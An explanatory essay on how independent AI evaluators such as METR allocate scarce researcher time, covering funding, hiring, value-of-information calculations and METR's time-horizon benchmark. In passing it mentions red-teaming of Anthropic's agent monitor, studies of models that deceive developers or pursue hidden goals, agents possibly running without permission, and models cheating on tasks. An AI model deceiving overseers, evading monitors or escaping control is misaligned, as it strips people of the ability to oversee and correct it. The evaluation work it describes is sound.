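# How independent AI evaluators should use their scarce staff

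## Who the evaluators are and why staff are their limit

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's systems, or checks the company's claims about their safety, and is not owned by that company. Most of this work covers the strongest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A growing share covers agents, which are programs built on those models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Evaluators try to find out what a system can do, whether it might act against the intentions of the people running it, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it if it did.

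The field is small and a few years old. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked its best-known member, METR, for help, and METR has a few dozen people. A researcher who spends a week on one request can't spend it on another, so the natural unit for measuring this work is the staff-week, meaning one person's full-time work for one week. How evaluators should divide those weeks among very different kinds of work is unsettled.

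### The main bodies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it, and by August 2026 it had about 35 staff. Donations pay for most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office adds a small amount. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

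Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers or secretly pursue goals. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on methods for keeping a system safe even if the model inside it is trying to get round them, which it calls AI control.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker. That grant is nearly half of the total funding listed from Coefficient since 2022. Unlike METR, Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes.

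Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it both does its own work and funds outside work (METR lists it as a supporter). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both, but both need specialists whom the companies and the nonprofits also want to hire.

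### Four kinds of output

A capability benchmark measures what models can do by scoring every model the same way on a fixed set of tasks. In MirrorCode, a joint benchmark by Epoch and METR, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Agents can already finish rebuilds that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June.

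An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although the programmers thought AI was making them faster (METR, *June August 2025 Progress Report*, 2025). A benchmark could not have produced that result, because it doesn't include a human user.

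A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies often set one out in a risk report, their own assessment of the risks their models pose. In a review, outsiders examine the argument and publish a judgement on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *Updates* includes several examples, such as a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

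Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary, to find failures before others do. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Real projects often mix these four categories. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR investigated whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, confidential information from the companies and the three weeks of red-teaming at Anthropic. A pre-release evaluation, an outside test of a model before its developer makes it public, can also combine benchmark scores with adversarial probing. It is still useful to separate the categories because they require different skills and reach different people.

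### Who can act on the results

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps how evaluation results travel from evaluators to developers, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Dave, Truong and colleagues drew the map as the basis for a computer simulation, so it shows who might respond to results but doesn't prove that anyone did.

The developer has the most direct power. It can postpone a release, restrict what a model may do or repair a safeguard. Several developers have tied such decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies call for stronger protection. Legislators and regulators act less directly. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe a model's abilities themselves and rely on published scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Evaluators can supply some of this information.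 For example, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents.

Funders include philanthropists choosing which safety research to support and investors choosing which AI companies to back. An evaluator can't choose which readers act on its results, and investors may be more attentive than philanthropists. METR is best known for a chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In the Odd Lots episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the podcast's co-host Tracy Alloway said that a lot of investment decisions were being based on the chart. Painter replied that METR measures these things to judge whether AI systems could escape human control, and that it engages little with the business side.

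Other researchers can reuse methods and software. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. The public also matters, though most accounts put it last, because people choose products as customers and legislators as voters. They hear about evaluations mainly through the press.

### People are scarcer than money

The clearest evidence of a staff shortage comes from METR. In April 2026, when METR had about 30 staff, Painter told Odd Lots that it was turning down opportunities because "we don't have the staff that we need to make those things happen".

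METR's finances were changing quickly at the time. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, as part of a $38 million package shared with the research organisation RAND (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) still appealed for funds, saying that METR could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026 for each of three main lines of work. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

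That summer, Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times its present size, and that it had raised the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talented people. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 relayed the interview in detail in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage was already limiting which questions the team could study, and that he would be glad to see the whole field grow tenfold.

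A rough calculation supports Barnes. If METR paid all 35 people its top advertised salary, wages would come to about $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would cover them for four years, or a staff twice as large for two. METR's finances are tighter than this suggests, because the calculation leaves out benefits, computing and overheads, and because donors may spread their commitments over several years or attach them to particular projects. Even so, a lack of money for wages does not seem to be why METR had 35 people rather than 70.

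Money also plays a part in the staff shortage. In an earlier, undated appeal for donations, Barnes also named hiring as the central constraint, but added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. She explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work for those companies, because it has to understand current safety research well enough to judge the companies' arguments. METR's recruitment page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, but METR has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth far more than the salary. An evaluator with a large enough budget could presumably close part of that gap. "Talent is the constraint" is best read as a claim that, at the pay METR offered in mid-2026, more donations did not quickly turn into more researchers.

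Factors other than pay also affect where people work. Painter told Business Insider that more company employees might move to METR if clear regulation gave the work an established role. 金融界 mentions a bill under discussion in Washington that would require large developers to undergo outside security audits, which would also increase demand for auditors. METR kept hiring between March and June, taking on graduates of leading PhD programmes, giving permanent jobs to some of its contractors and recruiting an experienced chief operating officer.

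METR's staff is spread thin. For example, eleven people, including Barnes, contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on model capabilities. That is close to a third of METR's August headcount, though they may not all have worked on it full-time and METR may have grown by then.

Evaluators also face limits other than staff, and for some kinds of work these may matter more. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), testers complained that companies sometimes gave them days with a new model where they had once had weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they hit its usage cap before they could run a thorough evaluation, which extra staff would do little to fix. Costs other than wages can also limit the work. Chris Canal, who runs the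 evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would have needed unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed most of these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

These limits affect the four outputs unevenly. A pre-release test under a tight deadline depends heavily on what the company allows, while much less permission is needed for a benchmark of models already on sale or an uplift study with publicly available tools. METR has free use of many models and money in hand, but the number of capable people still determines how many projects it can take on.

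### What the same people would otherwise do

When skilled people are scarce, salary understates the cost of employing one. A fuller measure is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of that person's time. If a researcher leaves a promising safety project to join an evaluator, the world gains an evaluation but loses whatever that project would have produced.

Early in 2026, people argued about this publicly in the comments under Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The post defended Anthropic's decision to loosen its safety policy, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates to 24 February. The older policy was an "if-then commitment" under which the company would put stronger safeguards in place or stop if a model reached a certain level of ability. Evaluators had a natural role in that plan, since somebody had to measure whether a model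 had reached that level.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, argued that the plan had absorbed much of the talent available for AI safety and had not worked. He said most of those people had gone to the AI companies, with the next largest share going to METR and Apollo Research. Barnes disagreed about METR, writing that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. She said she considered this when hiring because she did not want to pull people away from other good work.

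Another commenter doubted that. He recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and he listed fourteen, including Barnes, who he thought would probably have been working on something related without METR. Barnes answered name by name. Several had come straight from university or out of a doctorate, others had come from grantmaking or policy work, and a few had been unusually free to move for personal reasons. She admitted that her first wording had been too strong but stood by the substance, and for contrast she named about thirty people who had joined Anthropic after years of technical safety work.

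Habryka accepted that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but he objected to the measure. He had never meant to restrict his claim to technical researchers, because he thought organisers, entrepreneurs and good communicators were scarcer and more valuable. Barnes replied that the UK AI Security Institute was probably a lot larger than METR or Apollo, and that Coefficient Giving probably employed more people of the kind Habryka had in mind.

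The two sides disagreed mainly about which people are scarce, and less about who works at METR. Barnes counted full-time technical safety researchers, and by that count METR had taken very little from the rest of the field by early 2026. It had taken considerably more if the count includes anyone capable who already cared about the problem. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of what the fourteen would have done instead, and long familiarity with AI safety is weak evidence that someone would otherwise have produced something useful.

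Some later hires fit Barnes's description less well. Benton announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026) that he would soon join METR. METR also lists Ryan Greenblatt, well known for his research at Redwood, among its technical staff. Hires like these clearly take people away from safety work elsewhere. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much that work was achieving, and Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Hiring a new graduate takes less from other safety work, but new graduates need guidance from experienced colleagues, whose time is the scarcest. Evaluators face the same tradeoff internally, since a senior researcher who spends three weeks attacking a company's monitoring system cannot spend them checking its risk report.

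## How to estimate what an evaluation is worth

Staff-weeks measure the staff time a project takes, but not what its results are worth. Decision theory has a common measure for that, the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. By this measure, even a well-researched finding has value only if somebody might choose differently because of it.

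### Value of information

The theory dates from 1961, when Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* showed how to work out whether a further sample of data is worth its cost. Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The mathematical theory of communication already had a measure of information, based only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, losing all one's assets and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. A theory of how much uncertainty matters to a decision-maker must also include the consequences.

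Health economists now use the method routinely. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) recommended it for deciding which medical studies to fund. They wrote that most research priorities came from consensus among experts and other interested parties, which tends to lack transparency and leaves room for special interests. Evaluators who receive more requests than their staff can handle have a similar problem.

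The calculation compares a decision made now with one made after seeing the evaluation's result. In both cases, the decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected loss given what they know at the time. Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The value of the information is the difference between the two expected losses.

In symbols, let θ be the unknown fact, d the decision, L(d, θ) the resulting loss and E the expected value. If the decision-maker could learn θ exactly, then:

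Value of perfect information = min over d of E(L(d, θ)) − E(min over d of L(d, θ))

A real study gives a result x that is only a clue to θ, so the decision-maker does the best they can given x:

Value of imperfect information = min over d of E(L(d, θ)) − E(min over d of E(L(d, θ) | x))

Both formulas start from the expected loss of the best choice available now. In the second half of each, the choice is made after the information arrives, so it can depend on what was learned. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also describes a version for learning the exact value of just one of several unknowns, which gives the most that any research on that unknown could be worth. Such ceilings are easy to calculate, and if the ceiling is below the cost of a study, there is no need to design the study.

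Information can't have negative value for someone who uses it perfectly, because they can always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this point about the advice that AI systems give to people such as doctors, but it applies to any information. Real decision-makers use information less reliably, so the point may not hold for them.

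### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, releasing a safe one causes no loss, and delaying causes a loss of 15 whether or not the model is dangerous. These numbers are invented. Without a test, releasing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than the loss of 15 from delaying, so the company releases the model.

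If the company could first learn whether the model was dangerous, it would delay only if it was, and its expected loss would be 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.5, and no test of this model can be worth more.

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. If a test gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the chance of a warning is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. Releasing it would then have an expected loss of 47, compared with 15 for delaying, so the company delays. After a clean result, the company releases the model. The overall chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 2%. The expected loss with the test is therefore 0.17 × 15 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.55, compared with 10 without it, so the test is worth 5.45.

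| Test | Chance of a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 10 | – |
| Perfect information | 10% | 100% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Detects 80%, false alarms 10% | 17% | 47% | 4.55 | 5.45 |
| Detects 40%, false alarms 10% | 13% | 31% | 7.95 | 2.05 |
| Detects 40%, false alarms 30% | 31% | 13% | 10 | 0 |

The test in the bottom row carries some information, since a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to 13%. But delay is the better choice only when that chance is above 15%, which is the loss from delay divided by the loss from a dangerous release. The test is therefore worth nothing, because the company releases regardless of the result.

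The estimates so far assume that the company delays whenever a warning justifies it. If it acts on a warning only 30% of the time, the value of the test that detects 80% of dangerous models falls to about 1.64, and the value of the one that detects 40% with few false alarms falls to about 0.62. Suppose these tests take 28 and 3 staff-weeks respectively. The weaker test then yields a value of about 0.21 per staff-week and the stronger one about 0.06. This favours the weaker test only if the evaluator has another good use for the 25 staff-weeks it saves, such as testing other models, because running the weaker test nine times on the same model would not multiply its value by nine.

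The same test can be valuable for one model and worthless for another. If the chance of danger were 2% instead of 10%, even a warning from the stronger test would raise it only to 14%, and the company would release anyway. Perfect information is worth most, 12.75, when the chance of danger is 15% and the company has no preference between releasing and delaying. An evaluation's value therefore depends on how close the decision is as well as on the stakes.

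The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. The 100 might include harm to the public that the company would never have to pay for. If the company cared about only 30 of the 100, then after a warning from the stronger test it would expect to lose about 14 by releasing, slightly less than the cost of delay, so it would release. An evaluator that cares about the public should use the full 100 to judge how good a decision is, but the company's own figure to predict what the company will do. This difference is one reason a company might ignore warnings that outsiders find compelling.

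### What the textbook case leaves out

An evaluator needs to estimate an output's decision value, which is how much better it expects decisions to be with the output than without it. This can be much lower than the textbook figure, and is occasionally higher.

If there is a 50% chance that another evaluator would have run an equivalent test in time, the value of running it falls by half. Amin and colleagues express this as a marginal value, which is the value of the old and new information together minus the value of the old information alone. They show that the marginal value can also exceed the value of the new information on its own. For example, two of the worthless tests in the bottom row of the table are worth about 0.15 together if their errors are unrelated, because warnings from both raise the chance of danger to 16.5%, just enough to justify delay.

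A result may also arrive too late to affect the decision. It may still inform the next one, but results go out of date. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. They estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a deliberate update. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, and other systems will change at different speeds.

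Even timely findings are useless if nobody has the capacity to respond. Zhang and Esposito prove this for a firm whose repairs can't depend on what its evaluations find, and their case suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Reviewers scored 2,611 of the agent's interviews between March and August 2026, in batches about two weeks apart, but the firm changed the agent's live version only three times. Zhang and Esposito suggest that repairs were scarcer than information, though they note that saving up changes for a few large updates would produce the same pattern.

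Their study also shows how hard it is to tell whether an evaluation deserves credit. Reviewers' average rating of a pre-release version fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, and the fault never reached the live version. The evaluation may have helped keep it out, but engineers did not cite an evaluation finding in the change log, and they may have noticed the fault themselves.

These discounts multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody else would run the stronger test, an 80% chance that it finishes in time and a 30% chance that the company acts on a warning. The test's decision value is then 5.45 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.65, roughly an eighth of the textbook figure of 5.45. This calculation treats the factors as independent, but they may not be, since a company that gives testers too little time may also be unlikely to act on their warnings.

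A result is worth more when several audiences can use it, but adding up their responses can count the same benefit twice. If the company would act on 30% of warnings and a regulator would step in on 20% of those the company ignored, the chance that somebody acts is 44%, not 50%. Some audiences have different decisions to make. *From More to Better* (2026), which covers the testing of digital products, proposes that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but not that every evaluation should decide whether a product launches. For example, a test of a coding agent's debugging can help developers fix a weakness that would never have justified holding the product back.

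An evaluation can have benefits before anyone sees a result, because a company that expects an outside test may fix problems in advance. If this lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 8%, the expected loss from releasing would fall by 2, nearly as much as the value of the weaker test. The effect is hard to measure because, when it works, the test result is clean and no decision visibly changes. Expecting a test could also lead the company to concentrate on whatever it thinks the testers will check.

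Finally, people can misread a result. In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of new information is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly, so the information does harm when the penalty is larger. They focus on people who treat two pieces of evidence as independent when both draw on the same sources. An evaluator's readers could easily make this mistake. For example, if an outside review relies mostly on the company's own test results, a regulator who treats the review and the company's risk report as separate confirmations will be too confident.

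People can also use a result sensibly and still make a worse decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who receives advice and then decides whether further inquiry is worth the effort. The advice can persuade them that it isn't, even when further inquiry would have led to a better choice. An outside evaluation might similarly persuade a company that its own testing isn't worth the effort.

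Suppose that the company in the example would normally run the stronger test itself, at a cost of 3.5. Its expected loss from the release decision is then 4.55. If an outside evaluator gives it the result of the weaker test for free, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 7%. The company's own test is then worth only 3.3, less than it costs, so the company skips it. After a warning, the company still runs its own test. The expected loss from the release decision rises from 4.55 to about 7.4, assuming that the two tests' errors are unrelated. The company is slightly better off because it usually saves the 3.5, but the public is worse off if it bears the harm from a dangerous release.

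### Whether decision-makers use findings

The 30% response rate in the example was invented, but researchers have measured how often governments act on evidence. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time.

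The cities were very well placed to use the results. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking the departments involved whether they had used the tested version since the trials, and in 27% of cases they had.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that had no effect or a negative one. It mattered far more whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the letter or email was new. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials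 within the same city. Researchers and practitioners who forecast the results had expected a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because staff already send it routinely, but somebody has to take the initiative to keep sending a new one. The trials improved the outcomes that cities cared about by an average of 0.89 percentage points, but adopting every change with a positive effect would have improved them by 2.70. City officials said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

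The 27% figure is probably too high an estimate of how often evidence changes a decision. Cities adopted a quarter of the changes that had not worked, so some cities would presumably have gone ahead whatever the trial found. To get a better estimate, we would need to compare them with decision-makers who never saw the evidence.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, made that comparison with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% came. The researchers surveyed the municipalities by phone 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders, and attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close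 to zero or about twice the estimate. Averaged over all the mayors invited, including those who stayed away, the effect is about 4 points.

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, changed their beliefs after seeing studies of early childhood programmes. The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly as much as they should have. In one comparison, a study almost 11 times as large as another should have received almost 11 times the weight relative to the officials' prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all.

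This evidence suggests that evaluators should often spend less effort on making a result more precise and more effort on fitting it to a decision that somebody already has to make. A capability threshold in a company's release process is a bit like a letter that a city already sends, because staff already have to check the threshold before each release and a new result can fit into that procedure. A recommendation to start doing something new is more like a new letter. Companies can also remove such procedures, and Anthropic loosened its if-then commitments in February 2026.

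AI companies are only loosely comparable to cities. They should be less responsive because delaying a major model costs far more than rewording a letter, but a serious danger is also a much stronger reason to act than a small improvement in bill payments. Without direct evidence about a company, a response rate between 5% and 30% seems a reasonable first guess.

### The case against a single number

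Mougan, Morlock and colleagues argue that no single metric captures how informative an evaluation is. Their article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026), is about how much testing the EU can require of the companies that make the most advanced models. Several co-authors work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. An evaluation must therefore give them enough information about the risk, burden the company no more than an equally effective evaluation would, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. That burden includes intrusion into the company's systems as well as cost, so an evaluation that takes an evaluator only a few staff-weeks could still be disproportionate.

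Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation more informative when it reflects real-world conditions, detects meaningful changes in a model's performance, relates closely to the risk in question and follows good measurement practice. An evaluation can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, so comparing evaluations requires several metrics, with their uncertainties, and a judgement about which differences matter for the particular risk.

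HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval takes few resources to run, but it gives the model the specific code that contains the flaw, so failure is more informative than success, which is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to need the most resources. None of them makes the others redundant, because each can reach some level of effectiveness with fewer resources than the other two.

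This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of decision value, but not to give up on estimating it. Once someone has specified the decision, the losses and the test's error rates, the arithmetic gives a single number. But all four qualities affect the error rates, which are mostly guesses. Measuring a detection rate of 80%, for instance, would take a collection of models already known to be dangerous. The guesses can also change which test is the better use of staff time. If the weaker test in the example detected 20% of dangerous models instead of 40%, its value per staff-week would fall from 0.21 to about 0.035, below that of the stronger test.

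Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with quick tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. This makes sense if the quick test rarely misses a real danger. Suppose a screening test takes three staff-weeks and flags 95% of dangerous models but also 40% of safe ones. If the evaluator runs the 28-week test only on flagged models, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, it spends an average of about 16 staff-weeks per model instead of 28. The value rises from 5.45 to 5.92 because the company delays a model only if it fails both tests, which removes most of the false alarms.

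Because the inputs are so uncertain, evaluators should use ranges and rely on the method mainly when the differences between projects are large. Smaller differences require judgement. It would still help to write down beforehand which decision a project is meant to inform, who will make it and what they would probably do without the result, so that the evaluator can check later whether the project affected the decision.

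## A capability benchmark: METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is not meant to serve any single decision. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. It is difficult to say whether 60% on one test is more impressive than 40% on another, but most people have some idea of what a two-hour job involves.

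### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that software can score. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes about eight hours.

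METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 of the original tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the length instead.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR records how often they succeed. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this pattern for each agent, using a formula equivalent to:

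Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR can read the time horizon off the curve.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and β is 1. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes people | Chance that the agent succeeds |
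|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, because it succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks. If β were lower, the curve would be flatter and the gap wider. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would be just over a minute for the example agent. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

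A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Faster growth and too few long tasks

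Kwa and colleagues estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was about 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days). If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which had 228 tasks. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

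The larger set could measure the strongest models for little more than three months. In its progress report for December to February, METR described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

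To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. At version 1.1's rate of growth, that many doublings would take nearly a year.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) gives these figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. At that rate, models would reach a working month by about mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original projection. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as they were for the long tasks in version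 1.1, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

The update also covered work that requires judgement and that software can't easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

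There are only a few of these judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Models that could design good evaluations would relieve the staff shortage, but METR's experts still had to do this work themselves.

### The cost of keeping a benchmark useful

The original study used more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours, or about 63 weeks of full-time work. Contractors supplied much of that time, so the total doesn't measure METR's own staff time, but the paper also had 26 authors. Excluding the tasks that take seconds, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR needed about two attempts for each completion time it could use.

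Longer tasks would require far more work. Four attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 120 weeks, nearly twice the total for the original study. If about half the attempts failed, getting four usable times for each task would take more than 230 weeks. The amount of work required helps explain why METR relied on estimates.

Other benchmarks have also become expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. The post argues that tests hard enough for the best models will keep getting more expensive as the models improve.

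Once the tasks exist, measuring each new model typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. METR has to set up access, choose the software that gives the model its tools, and run about 1,000 attempts, often restarting when something breaks. Several people then check suspicious runs for cheating. If two people worked on this full-time, each measurement would take two to four staff-weeks.

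METR added more than 20 models to its page between March 2025 and May 2026. It had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns that it may skip releases because its capacity is limited.

The hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, stopped being useful about as quickly. When Epoch launched this level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated. That was 14 months after the launch, the same interval as between METR's first time horizon paper and its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

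METR's time horizon is easier to extend than Epoch's Tier 4. No model can score above 100% on Tier 4, so Epoch would need harder problems and a new scale to distinguish between stronger models. METR can add longer tasks and continue the same series, although its next update took six months.

Researchers can also combine saturated benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put results from many tests on one scale. This method reuses existing scores, so evaluators don't have to time people doing tasks. But a score on the resulting scale has no everyday meaning, unlike a time horizon of two hours.

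In November 2026, METR used evidence that took even less work to gather. OpenAI had just published a record of its models' pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI code that the models had not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

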